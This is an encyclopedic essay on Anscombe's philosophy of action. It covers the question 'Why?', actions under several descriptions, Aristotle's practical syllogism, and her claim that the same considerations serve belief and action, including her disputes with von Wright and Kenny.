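# Anscombe's parallel between theoretical and practical reasoning, and what it says about acting for reasons

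## Intentional action, the question "Why?" and the practical syllogism

People reason about what is so and about what to do. Suppose the last bus leaves at eleven and the stop is ten minutes' walk away. A host who sees his guest still on the sofa at five to eleven can conclude from those two facts that she will miss the bus. Had the guest been watching the clock, she could have acted on the same two facts and left at a quarter to. Philosophers call the host's reasoning theoretical. It goes from considerations, or premises (things the reasoner takes to be so), to the truth of a further proposition. The guest's would have been practical reasoning, or practical inference, which starts from an objective (something the reasoner aims to get or do) and moves through considerations about how to achieve it towards an action.

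Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), a British philosopher and a pupil of Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that theoretical and practical reasoning are parallel, in that the same considerations, with the same connections between them, can serve a belief or an action. This claim rests on an account of intentional action and a reading of Aristotle, both of which Anscombe (1957) set out in *Intention*, in some ninety pages. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), calls the book the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action.

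The book exists in three slightly different versions. *Anscombe's Intentions*, a catalogue of the differences, lists changes in the second impression of 1958 and more in the second edition of 1963, with the most important in the pages on practical reasoning. Philosophers mostly quote the 1963 text but date it 1957. Anscombe returned to practical reasoning in "Practical Inference", an essay on the work of the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. She wrote it in 1974, but it was not published until 1989, in a volume on von Wright's philosophy. It was reprinted under its present short title in a 2005 collection of her essays.

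Rachael Wiseman reads *Intention* as a product of the ethical and political disputes of 1956 to 1958, when Anscombe was working on the book and publicly opposing Oxford University's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. The book's opening pages, though, are about a puzzle over words.

### The question "Why?"

We speak of intention in three ways. A woman intends to take a walk tomorrow, a man trips his brother intentionally, and a clerk works late with the intention of impressing her manager. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, quotes Anscombe's resolve to consider first what a person actually does. This reverses the order suggested by another view, which treats intentions as items in the mind that sometimes produce actions. That view is natural because a person can form an intention and never act on it.

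Her proposal is that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives the person's reason for acting. The word has other uses. Speaks gives an everyday example of each:

- "They're serving french fries in the cafeteria." Why? The sign said so. That is evidence for believing the statement.
- The lights in the house went out. Why? A fuse blew. That is a cause.
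- A man left the lecture and went back to his office. Why? He needed more coffee. That is a reason for acting.

Only the coffee answers Anscombe's question. But she saw that it would be circular to explain her "Why?" as the one that asks for reasons for acting, and then to explain intentional action by that "Why?". She therefore approached the matter indirectly, by looking for answers with which a person refuses the question by showing that it does not apply to what they are doing.

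One such answer is "I was not aware I was doing that." Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines a man who sprays his lawn with grass killer, believing it is weed killer. A neighbour asks why he is spraying grass killer on his lawn. His reply, "This is grass killer!?", gives no reason, good or bad, and shows that he was not spraying grass killer intentionally.

A person can also refuse the question because the movement was involuntary. Since "involuntary" looks like just another word for what Anscombe was trying to explain, she picked out a narrow class of involuntary movements that she could describe without using the word. These are bodily movements that a person knows of without observing them, but whose cause the person cannot know without observing it. Her example is the jerk that sometimes goes through the whole body as one falls asleep.

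The last way to refuse the question is to answer with only evidence or a cause. Someone says that she is going for a run this evening. If she explains, "I always do on Tuesdays, whatever I tell myself", she has made a prediction and given evidence for it. If she says that a run would clear her head, she has expressed an intention. Causes can be harder to distinguish from reasons when they are mental. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" does answer a "Why?" about something a person did, and the speaker knows the answer without investigating, but being startled was not her reason. Anscombe called this mental causality. She did not claim that mental causes can always be sharply distinguished from reasons, and "I put it down because he told me to" may give either.

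Speaks counts only ignorance and involuntariness as ways of refusing the question "Why?", and from them he builds a definition on which a person does something intentionally if she knows without observation both that she is doing it and what causes it. He then gives two counterexamples. A dizzy man may know without observation that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet he is not falling intentionally. A self-deceived woman may do something intentionally but be wrong about why she does it. These cases count against the reconstruction more than against Anscombe. "Because I'm dizzy" states a cause, so on her account the man has refused the question. She also explicitly allows "I don't know why I did it" as an answer that does not refuse the question, so she does not require people to be right about their reasons. The worry about circularity is harder to answer. To distinguish "because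 I'm dizzy" from "because I needed coffee", one must already have some understanding of the difference between a cause and a reason, and Anscombe relied on a series of examples to convey it. Her critics have pressed her hardest on a further question, whether a reason might itself be a kind of cause.

A person who answers "For no particular reason" is not refusing the question "Why?". Singh quotes Anscombe's comparison with being asked how much money one has in one's pocket, where "None" is a perfectly good answer. A man who doodles during a telephone call and, when asked why, says he had no reason was still doodling intentionally. On Singh's reading, everyone who acts for a reason acts intentionally, but people can also act intentionally for no reason. He notes that some of Thompson's remarks elsewhere suggest that acting intentionally and acting for a reason coincide for Anscombe. The pocket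 comparison favours Singh. Anscombe did limit the exception, however. She held that the answer does not always make sense, since we might be unable to understand the person who gave it. She also argued that if people never had any other answer, there would be no such question and no such thing as intentional action.

### One action under several descriptions

The man with the grass killer was intentionally spraying his lawn but not intentionally spraying grass killer, although there was only one act of spraying. Thompson's example is Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. Philosophers say that an action is intentional *under a description*. Any action has many true descriptions, and the question "Why?" may apply to it under only some of them.

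Anscombe's own example has become one of the best known in the field. A man is working a pump that feeds the cistern from which a household gets its drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison, whose effects, in the passage that God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reproduces, nobody notices until it is too late for a cure. The man at the pump knows about the poison and wants the household dead. Four things are true of him:

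- A. He is moving his arm up and down.
- B. He is pumping.
- C. He is filling the cistern.
- D. He is poisoning the household.

In Anscombe's example, a man is moving his arm (A). If we ask why, the answer is that he is pumping (B). He is pumping to fill a cistern (C), and he is filling it to poison the people who drink from it (D). Each answer to "Why?" redescribes what he was already doing in terms that take in more of the circumstances. Given the pump, the pipes and the poison in the water, he only has to move his arm to poison the drinkers. Anscombe therefore counts one action with four descriptions. These form a means-end series, in which he does A in order to do B, B in order to do C, and C in order to do D. Each description after A gives an intention with which he does what the previous one mentions, and D gives an intention with which he does all the rest.

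The series leaves out many other true descriptions of what the man is doing. For example, he is wearing out the washer in the pump, and he may know it, but his only answer to "Why are you wearing out the washer?" is that he doesn't care about the washer. Anscombe considers a similar reply about the poisoning. Suppose the man knows what is in the water and says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." That falls outside the range of answers she uses to mark off intentional action, so for him the series would stop at C. She then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. Someone could easily give this reply insincerely, and even a sincere man would still have much to answer for, since people can be to blame for what they knowingly bring about without intending it.

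One can also ask "Why?" about D, the poisoning itself. The poisoner's answer is that he hopes for a change of government once these people are gone. That change is still to come, but the answer gives the intention with which he is poisoning them now.

### Aristotle's practical syllogism

In the second half of *Intention*, Anscombe reaches the same series from the opposite end, through Aristotle. A syllogism is an argument in which two premises yield a conclusion. Aristotle thought that something with this form could result in an action, and readers now call it the practical syllogism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he introduces it formally in chapter 7 of that treatise, which is about how the soul moves an animal's body.

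The chapter opens by asking why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, answers with a comparison. When a person thinks about the unchanging objects of science and puts two premises together, she at once grasps the conclusion, and the end of the business is a truth that she sees. In the practical case the two premises result in an action. Someone thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man, and straightway he walks, so long as nothing prevents him. A longer example concerns a coat:

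- I need a covering. A coat is a covering. So I need a coat.
- What I need I ought to make. I need a coat. So I make a coat.

Aristotle insists that the conclusion here, "I must make a coat", is an action. He then traces the reasoning back to where work can start. If there is to be a coat, there must first be B, and if B then A, so the man begins by getting A. (B could be cloth and A thread.) The premises of action are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". Here the premise of the good is that a covering would meet a need, and the premise of the possible is that a coat is a way of having one.

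Aristotle returns to the comparison in book VI, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that pursuit and avoidance are in desire what affirmation and denial are in thinking. He traces action to choice, and choice to desire together with reasoning towards an end. Book VII has a still shorter syllogism, which Grimi (2012) quotes in *The Rediscovery of Practical Syllogism in G.E.M. Anscombe's Philosophy*. Aristotle writes that if everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this thing is sweet, then a man who is able to taste it and is not prevented must at once do so, just as in other matters the soul must at once affirm the conclusion.

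Anscombe complained that modern readers had taken the practical syllogism for ordinary argument about a moral subject, ending in a statement of the form "I ought to do such-and-such". She sharpened the complaint in the 1963 edition, in a passage that *Anscombe's Intentions* singles out as the most significant change in the book. Her example there is this: John starts from Chartres around five, Paris is sixty miles away, and he will average sixty miles an hour, so he will arrive at about six. This reasoning is theoretical because it is an argument that something is true, even though its subject is something a man will do and could turn out otherwise. She distinguishes it from what she calls the idle practical syllogism, a classroom example whose conclusion someone merely says to himself. Grimi treats the two as the same, but Anscombe says outright that the reasoning about John is not practical.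 In the practical syllogism proper, the premises are "on active service" and show the point of an action, which is the conclusion.

People who make a coat or work a pump rarely recite premises beforehand. Aristotle noticed that the mind does not stop over an obvious premise such as "I am a man". Anscombe went further and said that setting practical reasoning out in full would be absurd if the aim were to report what passes through people's heads. She valued Aristotle's account because it describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", a phrase McGinn quotes in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*. She had found the same order in the man at the pump. Thompson points out that Aristotle's account and hers run through this order in opposite directions. The question "Why?" leads from the moving arm up to the poisoning, while a person working out how to poison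 a household would start with the poisoning and reason down to something he can do with his arm. The order is present in what the man does even if he never went through such reasoning, provided he could give those answers if someone asked.

Anscombe says that she recognised the two orders as the same only after reaching her own results from different starting questions, which gives some support to her claim that they are. But Aristotle's treatise is about what sets a body in motion. He calls desire "the last or immediate cause of movement", and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article treats the whole work as a theory of efficient causes. Anscombe knew this, since she takes his remark that the same thing happens in thinking and in acting to mean that the same psychical mechanism produces the conclusion. Her claim about order keeps one part of Aristotle's account and leaves out the mechanism, so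 a philosopher who thinks that desires cause actions can also find support in chapter 7.

### Validity and soundness

Logicians distinguish two ways in which an argument can be in good order. Take this one:

- Every mammal breathes air.
- Every whale is a mammal.
- So every whale breathes air.

An argument is *valid* when its starting points, if they are in order, support its conclusion. For a theoretical argument of this strict kind, being in order means being true, and support means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. An argument is *sound* when it is valid and its starting points are in order. The argument about whales is both. If we replace "mammal" with "fish" throughout, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, because whales are not fish and most fish do not breathe air. Its conclusion is still true, so an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

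Only some of Aristotle's examples meet this standard. In a 1965 paper on Aristotle, quoted in *Anscombe's Intentions*, Anscombe returns to the walking example. She observes that if every man has got to walk, and the thinker is a man, it validly follows that he has got to walk. The first step of the coat example, from needing a covering to needing a coat, is not valid, because a blanket would also be a covering. Grimi gives a similar case, in which I need a car and every Ferrari is a car, but it does not follow that I need a Ferrari. Anscombe thought Aristotle might have mended the argument by adding that a coat is the best covering or the easiest to make, but she denied that it needed mending. In her view, it was no criticism of the syllogism as practical reasoning that "I need a coat" does not strictly follow, since a person who needs a covering, knows that a coat is one, and makes a coat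 has reasoned perfectly well.

Anscombe held that validity has a place in practical reasoning. In "Practical Inference" she wrote: "If there is practical inference, there must be such a thing as its validity."

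## Anscombe's view: the same considerations serve belief and action

A valid theoretical argument with true premises has a true conclusion. If practical reasoning can be valid as well, something in it has to do the work that truth does there. Anscombe's account of what does it, partly in *Intention* and partly in "Practical Inference", comes to three claims:

- The same considerations can support a belief or an action. They typically have the form "if this, then that", and they connect with one another in the same way in both cases.
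- The goodness of the end has the role in practical reasoning that the truth of the premises has in theoretical reasoning.
- Good is the object of wanting, as truth is the object of judgement.

One can accept that the same considerations serve belief and action without accepting any claim about goodness. A philosopher who thinks that ends are whatever people happen to want can still agree that a botanist and a gardener draw on the same facts about plants. Anscombe's illustration is also about plants.

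### The observer and the grower

In "Practical Inference" she imagines some substances, XYZ, that do wonders for plants. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, sets out her two conditionals, which come to this:

- If plants feed on XYZ, they will grow spectacularly.
- If XYZ are in the soil, the plants will feed on them.

An observer who finds XYZ in a flower bed can predict spectacular growth, and a grower who wants spectacular growth can put XYZ in the bed.

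| | The observer | The grower |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | XYZ are in the soil | Let there be spectacular growth |
| Attitude to it | She believes it | She wants it |
| Next | If XYZ are in the soil, the plants will feed on them | If the plants feed on XYZ, they will grow spectacularly |
| Next | If the plants feed on XYZ, they will grow spectacularly | If XYZ are in the soil, the plants will feed on them |
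| Where it ends | A belief that there will be spectacular growth | Putting XYZ in the soil |

Let *p* be "XYZ are in the soil", *q* "the plants feed on XYZ" and *r* "the plants grow spectacularly". The observer reasons: *p*; if *p* then *q*; if *q* then *r*; so *r*. The grower reasons: *r!*; if *q* then *r*; if *p* then *q*; so *p!*. The exclamation mark turns a statement into what Anscombe calls a fiat, which specifies how things are to be. Events can satisfy a fiat or fail to, just as a statement can be true or false.

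The observer starts from something she has found to be so, and the grower starts from something she wants. Their conditionals come in the opposite order, since the observer works forward from the chemicals to the growth and the grower works back from the growth to the chemicals. The mood of the verb also changes. Both columns mention spectacular growth, but the observer says that there will be some, and the grower says that there is to be some.

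The grower's column is also limited in what it can be about. Anscombe says that when we turn propositions into fiats, we have to keep to "future matters which our action can affect". Small gives the example of David Hume's death in 1776, which satisfies the fiat "Let Hume die in 1776" but which nobody can now make an objective. Some future events are also beyond our control. An astronomer who knows that the Moon will pass in front of the Sun on a certain day can predict that the sky will darken, but someone who wants a dark sky on another day can't use that knowledge to bring one about. The grower's reasoning must also arrive at something she can do straight away, so if she has no XYZ in the shed, she has to work out how to get some.

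The conditionals stay the same, and so does the way they fit together. If XYZ in the soil means that the plants will feed on them, and feeding on them means spectacular growth, then XYZ in the soil means spectacular growth. This connection makes both the observer's prediction and the grower's digging reasonable. One mistake can also spoil both. If rain washes XYZ out of the bed before the roots can reach them, the prediction is false and the digging was a waste of time. Small compares Anscombe's position to the thought that the road from Thebes to Athens is the same road as the one from Athens to Thebes. He also quotes Wiseman, who says that such conditionals record our knowledge, opinions and even prejudices "about what follows from what".

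Considerations need not be in "if… then" form to serve in reasoning. Aristotle's premise "A coat is a covering" has no "if" in it, but a person who needs a covering can gather from it that if he has a coat, he will have a covering.

The grower's column would be a fallacy if it were read as an argument for the truth of its last line. Even if there will be spectacular growth and XYZ in the soil would produce it, XYZ may not be in the soil, because manure might be responsible. But the grower makes no mistake when she goes from wanting the growth to putting XYZ in the soil. Anscombe proposes that the proof runs from the chemicals to the growth, as it does for the observer, and that the grower relies on it when she picks her means. Someone who instead expects practical premises to prove their conclusion will think that the grower either is not really reasoning or must be following special rules,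 and Anscombe's proposal avoids both conclusions.

### Where wanting belongs

The grower would do nothing if she did not want the growth, but that does not make "I want spectacular growth" the first premise of her reasoning. Anscombe writes in the table of contents of *Intention* that "'I want' does not rightly occur in the premises". The first premise has to mention something the person wants, but it does not have to mention the wanting. Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, reports that many contemporary philosophers do include the wanting. They take the simplest practical reasoning to have the form "I want to do one thing, I believe that doing another is a means to it, so I shall do the other". She admits that people often sum up their reasoning in this way.

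Anscombe's example is a farmer who wants a Jersey cow. He knows that the Hereford market has good ones, so he goes there. In her view, his reasoning has one premise, which is about the market, and adding "I want a Jersey cow" as another premise would misrepresent its form.

The same fact about the market can lead to different actions, depending on the farmer's end. As Small points out, a man trying to ruin the farm might stay away from Hereford precisely because the cows there are good, and a man with no interest in Jerseys could not use the fact at all. So we need to know the farmer's end before we can say what he should conclude. A premise stating that he wants a Jersey cow does not supply that end, because it is one more fact, this time about him, and it too can lead to different actions. Suppose a farmer is trying to cure himself of buying cattle he cannot afford. He reflects that he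 wants a Jersey cow and that Hereford has good ones, and decides to stay at home. He has used both of the supposed premises and reached the opposite result because he has a different end.

Anscombe found a more striking case in the work of the German philosopher Anselm Müller. A woman wants to kill her parents, and because she wants to, she consults a psychiatrist. Her wanting to kill them is, in Anscombe's phrase, "among the facts of the case". The want that moves her to act is the desire to be rid of the trouble. If killing her parents were her objective, she would be working out how to do it, and a psychiatrist would be about the last person to tell. The difference shows up when the cases are side by side:

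| Person | Objective | Considerations | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer who is after a cow | To have a Jersey cow | Hereford has good Jerseys | Goes to Hereford |
| Farmer who is cutting down | To stop buying cattle | He wants a Jersey cow; Hereford has good ones | Stays at home |
| Patient | To be rid of the trouble | She wants to kill her parents; a psychiatrist may be able to help | Consults a psychiatrist |

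A want can thus appear among the considerations, but then it is not the want that the reasoning serves. Alvarez gives a milder example, in which someone who wants to eat chocolate all the time suspects a physiological disorder and goes to a doctor. Alvarez therefore says only that "I want" is not *normally* a premise. As for the want that the reasoning does serve, Anscombe says in "Practical Inference" that "the end ought to be specified", but denies that the specification has the same position as a premise. When the grower says "I want spectacular growth, so I'm putting in XYZ", she uses the first clause to state what the rest of her reasoning is for.

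Alvarez adds that the premises of someone's practical reasoning are their reasons for acting, and that a reason has to count in favour of the action, at least in that person's eyes. The bare fact that I want to do something does not usually seem to me to count in favour of doing it, but what I see in it does, for instance that it would be fun or good for my health. She thinks it is a worse mistake to treat my wanting something as my reason than to treat my believing something as my reason. If I move because my house is too small for my books, my reason is what I believe, that the house is too small, and not the fact that I believe it. With wanting, neither the fact that I want a bigger house nor the bigger house itself is my reason for moving. A philosopher who thinks that wants cause actions can still agree with Anscombe about the premises, since a cause of what someone does need not be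 something they reason from.

The same point holds for belief in theoretical reasoning. The observer's premise is that XYZ are in the soil. If she wrote instead "I believe that XYZ are in the soil", nothing would follow about the plants, because their growth doesn't depend on what she believes. Small distinguishes the act of believing from its content, the thing believed. When someone reasons that all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal, each line is the content of a belief, and believing is the reasoner's attitude to the lines rather than a further line. As with wanting, there are exceptions. A man who has lost his keys may reason: "I believe I left them in the car, and I'm usually right about such things, so they're probably there." Here his belief is evidence, just as the woman's want was one of the facts of her case.

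Practical reasoning depends on belief as well as wanting. The grower believes both conditionals as firmly as the observer does, and without those beliefs she would have no reason to use XYZ. Her wanting corresponds to only one of the observer's beliefs, that XYZ are in the soil. The observer reasons along the conditionals from believing the chemicals are present to believing there will be growth, while the grower reasons back along them from intending the growth to intending to use the chemicals.

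Anscombe also denied that the want is a separate event that has to come before the decision. In *Practical Truth* (1993), a short paper on Aristotle, she points out that to choose a means is to choose it *as* a means. A person who decides to sign a contract so as to sell her car wants both to sign it and to sell the car, and both wants are in the one decision, even if she never decided to make selling the car her objective. Anscombe also complains in the paper that modern philosophers treat wanting as all of one kind and easy to see from what people do. Müller's patient wants something and also wants not to get it. Anscombe says people can do this, just as they can believe that some of their own beliefs are false.

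### Good ends and true premises

The observer can go wrong even if her reasoning is valid, for example if the laboratory mixed up the samples and there are no XYZ in the bed. Philosophers learn early to distinguish false premises from invalid reasoning, and Anscombe says at the end of "Practical Inference" that they are right to. She thinks it equally right to distinguish validity from goodness, because a good end plays the same role in practical reasoning as true premises do in theoretical reasoning. She called this "the great Aristotelian parallel".

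According to Small, it follows that a piece of practical reasoning is valid if the action would be good, supposing that its objective were good and its premises true. It is sound if it is valid, its objective is good and its premises are true. So truth still matters in practical reasoning. A grower who has a good objective but false beliefs about XYZ has reasoned unsoundly, as has one who has true beliefs but a bad objective.

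The man at the pump has a rotten end, since he is out to murder a household. His reasoning is still valid, because each thing he does serves the next, and a fellow conspirator could correct him if he had the pump connected to the wrong pipe. This is why Anscombe insisted in *Intention* that practical reasoning is not as such ethical. In one of Anscombe's examples, a man acts on the thought that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. He has said what he sees in the action, and there is no point in asking him what that is for. But she denies that his reasoning is safe from attack just because it contains no fallacy, because one can still attack the end.

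In *Practical Truth*, Anscombe brought the badness of an end closer to falsehood. Aristotle held that anyone who acts on a choice believes he is "doing well". On her reading, a wicked man who robs people successfully may correctly describe his action as getting money, and as taking it from this or that person, but he also takes it to be doing well, and that description is false. The fault in his end is thus also an error in his thinking. The 1974 essay needs only the more modest claim that a bad end, like a false premise, can spoil valid reasoning.

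The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the goodness of an end does not pass to the action as reliably as truth passes from premises to a conclusion. If a valid deductive argument has true premises, no further information can undo its conclusion. But even if the grower's garden is a good thing to improve and XYZ will do all she expects, using them may still be a bad idea because they will run off into a stream and kill the fish. Small raises this problem about another of Anscombe's examples. The goodness of the end can still have the role of true premises, in that both are separate from validity. To judge whether the action is good without qualification, we also have to consider the person's other ends and what else the action will bring about.

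Anscombe makes goodness the standard for ends because she thinks wanting has a special connection with goodness, as she argued in *Intention*. Without that connection, the standard would be arbitrary. Similarly, it makes sense to hold a judgement to the standard of truth because to judge that something is so is to take it to be true. Alvarez quotes the comparison from section 40, where good is "the object of wanting" and truth "the object of judgment", and the warning that follows it, that people judge things that are false and want things that are bad. The good that matters in an account of wanting is what the person conceives to be good, whether or not it really is.

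Anscombe's test is the question "What for?". If someone says he wants a thing, we can ask what he wants it for, or what is desirable about it, until he gives what she calls a desirability characterisation, a description that lets us see what attracts him, such as that it would be fun. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her conclusion that our concept of wanting requires "that a man should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". Bond also quotes a stronger condition, that the good the man has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good. Suppose a man wants a drink because he thinks it will do his stomach good. Health is a real form of good, so we understand him, even if the drink will make him ill. His mistake about the drink is like a mistake about a fact.

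Anscombe says that wanting something is intelligible only under a desirability characterisation, but that no such characterisation compels anyone to want the thing. She quotes the Latin tag *bonum est multiplex*, "the good is manifold". A person may see that a sea voyage would be an adventure and have no wish to go on one. Other philosophers have denied that wanting needs any connection with the good. If they are right, the claim about the role of good ends loses its support, but the claim about shared considerations is unaffected.

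The claim about wanting is modelled on Aristotle's comparison of pursuit and avoidance with affirmation and denial. In *Practical Truth* Anscombe stresses that he chose pursuit and avoidance, which are things people do, rather than feelings of attraction and aversion. She adds that avoiding going without something is pursuing it, just as denying the denial of a statement is affirming the statement. Saying "Yes" to health amounts to saying "No" to sickness. Feelings do not follow this rule, since someone may be repelled by the thought of being ill without being drawn to anything in particular. Pursuing something therefore corresponds to judging that something is so, while a passing inclination that a person does not act on would be a poor match.

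### Von Wright and the force of logic

"Practical Inference" responds to von Wright, who had a different idea of how an end and a belief about means support an action. On his schema, a person intends to bring something about and thinks he cannot do so unless he does a certain other thing, so he sets himself to do that other thing. For example, someone intends to make a hut fit to live in and thinks it will not be unless he heats it, so he sets about heating it.

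The word "unless" makes heating the hut a *necessary means*, one without which he cannot have what he is after. It also makes the reasoning look like *modus ponens*, the valid form *p*; if *p* then *q*; so *q*. "If I do not heat the hut, it will not be habitable" is logically equivalent to "If the hut is to be habitable, I heat it", so the objective seems to serve as *p* and heating the hut as *q*. Small says that many philosophers restrict valid practical reasoning to necessary means, and that this equivalence secures the validity of reasoning to such means.

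The grower does not fit the schema. Her conditionals make XYZ a *sufficient means*, a way of acting that would secure the growth, and she may know of several others. If only necessary means can give valid reasoning, she has not reasoned validly, and neither has a hungry person who eats a sandwich when there is also soup. Anscombe thought this was backwards. What matters, she argued, is that the means a person settles on will secure the end, even if others would have secured it too. A merely necessary means may be useless. In Small's example, I cannot drive to work without starting the engine, but if the garage door is stuck, there is no point in starting it.

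Anscombe also objected to the idea that logic can make anyone do anything. According to Small, much of "Practical Inference" argues against this idea of logical compulsion, and the argument applies to belief as much as to action. A man may intend to live in the hut, know that he must heat it first, and still not heat it. Similarly, a man who knows that his train runs only on weekdays and that today is Saturday may still stand on the platform waiting for it. It follows from what he believes that no train is coming, but he has not drawn that conclusion, and logic cannot make him draw it. We can criticise both men, but what they did was not logically impossible.

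This reply removes one apparent difference between the two kinds of reasoning. If premises compelled belief but could not compel action, theoretical inference would bind people in a way that practical inference could not. But premises compel neither, so the man in the hut has reasoned no worse than the man on the platform. Small thinks that philosophers now widely accept this point but are still puzzled about what to say in place of compulsion.

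Part of the difference remains, however. Joseph Raz, whom Small quotes, holds that there is always some defect in relying on a valid argument's premises while refusing its conclusion. That is true of the man on the platform, but not of a grower who wants spectacular growth, knows all about XYZ and uses manure instead. She has refused nothing that she ought to have accepted. Anscombe answers that practical grounds may *require* an action, when it is the only way to get the end, but that they are just as much grounds when they show only that the action will get it. If she is right, we have to give up the idea that good grounds always leave a reasoner with one acceptable conclusion. That seems acceptable, since we would otherwise have to say that nearly everyone who chooses between two adequate ways of doing something has stopped reasoning at the moment of choosing.

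The denial of compulsion rests on a distinction between logic, which concerns what follows from what, and psychology, which concerns what goes on in people when they draw conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses "psychologism" for the view that we should first work out how the mind operates and then build the theory of rationality on that. It describes almost all mainstream work on practical reasoning since the early 1970s as psychologistic, and presents the American philosopher Candace Vogler as a sharp exception who takes herself to be following Anscombe.

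Anscombe took the distinction very far in a dispute with von Wright, who held that the person who has the objective in a practical inference must also be the person who draws the conclusion. Small describes her counterexample, in which a woman tells a man that she wants to get a message to someone by four o'clock and will not manage it unless he takes it. She hands it to him and says no more, and because of their relationship he takes it. Anscombe held that in taking it he may be drawing the conclusion of the woman's reasoning, even though he does not share her aim and may not believe what she told him. She compared him to a person who sees what follows from someone else's assertions without believing any of them.

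Small does not think that the example works. The messenger surely has some objective of his own, such as keeping his job or staying out of trouble. Suppose he can see that he will never get there by four on foot. He then has to decide whether to do as she said or get the message there some other way, and his own aims bear on that decision. The comparison with belief also fails. A person can see what follows from someone else's assertions without believing it. The counterpart of the messenger's walking across town would be believing a conclusion on the strength of premises one does not believe, which is hardly inference. Small seems to be right about this. The distinction between logic and psychology shows that anyone can work out the means to the woman's end, just as anyone can work out the means to the grower's, but a person needs an end of their own to act on that reasoning.

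### From a difference of form to a difference of service

Anscombe did not always describe practical reasoning as a different use of the same considerations. In *Intention* she argued that there was "a difference of form" between reasoning that leads to action and reasoning for the truth of a conclusion, and that being about a special subject, such as what one ought to do, was not enough to make reasoning practical.

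Her example there was a man who reflects that Vitamin X is good for all men over sixty, that pigs' tripes are full of it, that he is a man over sixty, and that here are some pigs' tripes. He then takes some. She noted that nobody would think these premises entail "I'll have some". She thought he was certainly reasoning, but that this was a different type of reasoning from the kind in which premises prove a conclusion. His premises showed what good, or what use, the action was. Frey (2023) takes this up when she describes the practical syllogism as representing the action itself as a valid practical argument.

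Anscombe had earlier wanted to call practical inference a completely different form from theoretical inference, and had blamed Aristotle for speaking of the two as just the same. By 1974 her emphasis had changed, and she said that she must make amends to him. She now wrote that practical and theoretical inference use the same considerations, joined by the same logical relations, and that the difference is mainly in the "service" to which people put them.

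In 1957 Anscombe looked for an entailment from the premises about the tripes to the man's taking some, and found none. She later saw that there is an entailment in the other direction. If he eats some of this, and this is full of Vitamin X, then he gets some Vitamin X. A doctor watching him eat could use this ordinary inference to conclude that he had had his vitamins, and the man uses the same inference to choose his lunch. Anscombe came to this view partly through the work of Anthony Kenny, who had proposed a separate logic for practical reasoning. She kept his idea that practical reasoning runs in the opposite direction from proof, and concluded that if it does, a separate logic is unnecessary.

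Philosophers disagree over how much of a change this was. Small cites Vogler and Wiseman as reading the two discussions as expressing one position, and much in the texts supports this reading. In both works the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action, the want that the reasoning serves is not among the premises, and the premises show how the action will get the person what he wants. In the 1974 essay Anscombe even allows that practical inference has a distinct form, if all one means is that some of its sentences are quasi-imperative and its elements come in a different order. Once we are clear about how the two patterns are alike and different, she says, it seems "a matter of indifference" whether we speak of different kinds of inference.

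But Anscombe herself said that she owed Aristotle amends. Small says that she seems to change her mind, but that her remarks do not settle whether she did or how far. He does think they show that she came to find the contrast between form and subject matter inadequate for explaining what makes practical reasoning practical. The texts probably don't support a stronger conclusion. Her account of what a person does in reasoning practically is nearly the same in both works, but her account of the logic differs. In 1957 she gave the man with the tripes a type of reasoning of his own, while in 1974 he and the doctor watching him could rely on the same entailment. Small accepts that the use comes first but denies that this makes the question of form unimportant, because he thinks, developing an idea of Müller's, that the practical use changes the premises themselves.

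## The view that practical reasoning has a logic of its own

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny devised a separate logic for practical reasoning to solve a problem about means that would secure an end but aren't necessary for it. Anscombe came to think that practical reasoning didn't need a separate logic.

When a means is necessary, as heating was for von Wright's hut, *modus ponens* seems to lead from the end to the means. But suppose a woman wants *p*, and doing *r* is only one of several ways to bring it about. Her premises are *p* and "if *r* then *p*", and no ordinary rule leads from those to *r*. The step looks like the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as when someone argues that since the street is wet whenever it has rained, and the street is wet, it has rained.

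Anscombe's man over sixty, who takes some pigs' tripes because they are full of Vitamin X, repeatedly takes this kind of step. Small points out that eating from this dish is only one way of eating tripes, tripes are only one way of getting Vitamin X, and the man's health may not depend on Vitamin X at all. He would have reasoned just as well if he had swallowed a vitamin pill because Vitamin X is good for men over sixty. His premises entail only that the dish contains a type of food that is good for him. Anscombe thought that having several adequate means to choose from was "by far the most common situation for anyone pursuing an objective".

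### Making do with ordinary logic

One response is to look for a necessary means that includes the sufficient one. A woman who wants breakfast does not have to eat eggs, but perhaps she has to eat eggs, yogurt or oatmeal, and she can reach that conclusion by ordinary logic. John Broome, who treats necessary means as fundamental, then requires her to choose whichever option she believes is best. If several are equally good, Sarah Paul says that the woman "plumps" for one, and that plumping is not reasoning.

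Brown (2024), in *The Use of Reason*, objects that people seldom have such a list. A woman may make eggs because they are the first thing she thinks of, without believing that eggs, yogurt and oatmeal are the only possible breakfasts. We could complete the list by changing it to "eggs or some other means to breakfast", but then the conclusion is nearly trivial. She has decided only to get breakfast somehow, and the thought that led her to choose eggs no longer counts as reasoning.

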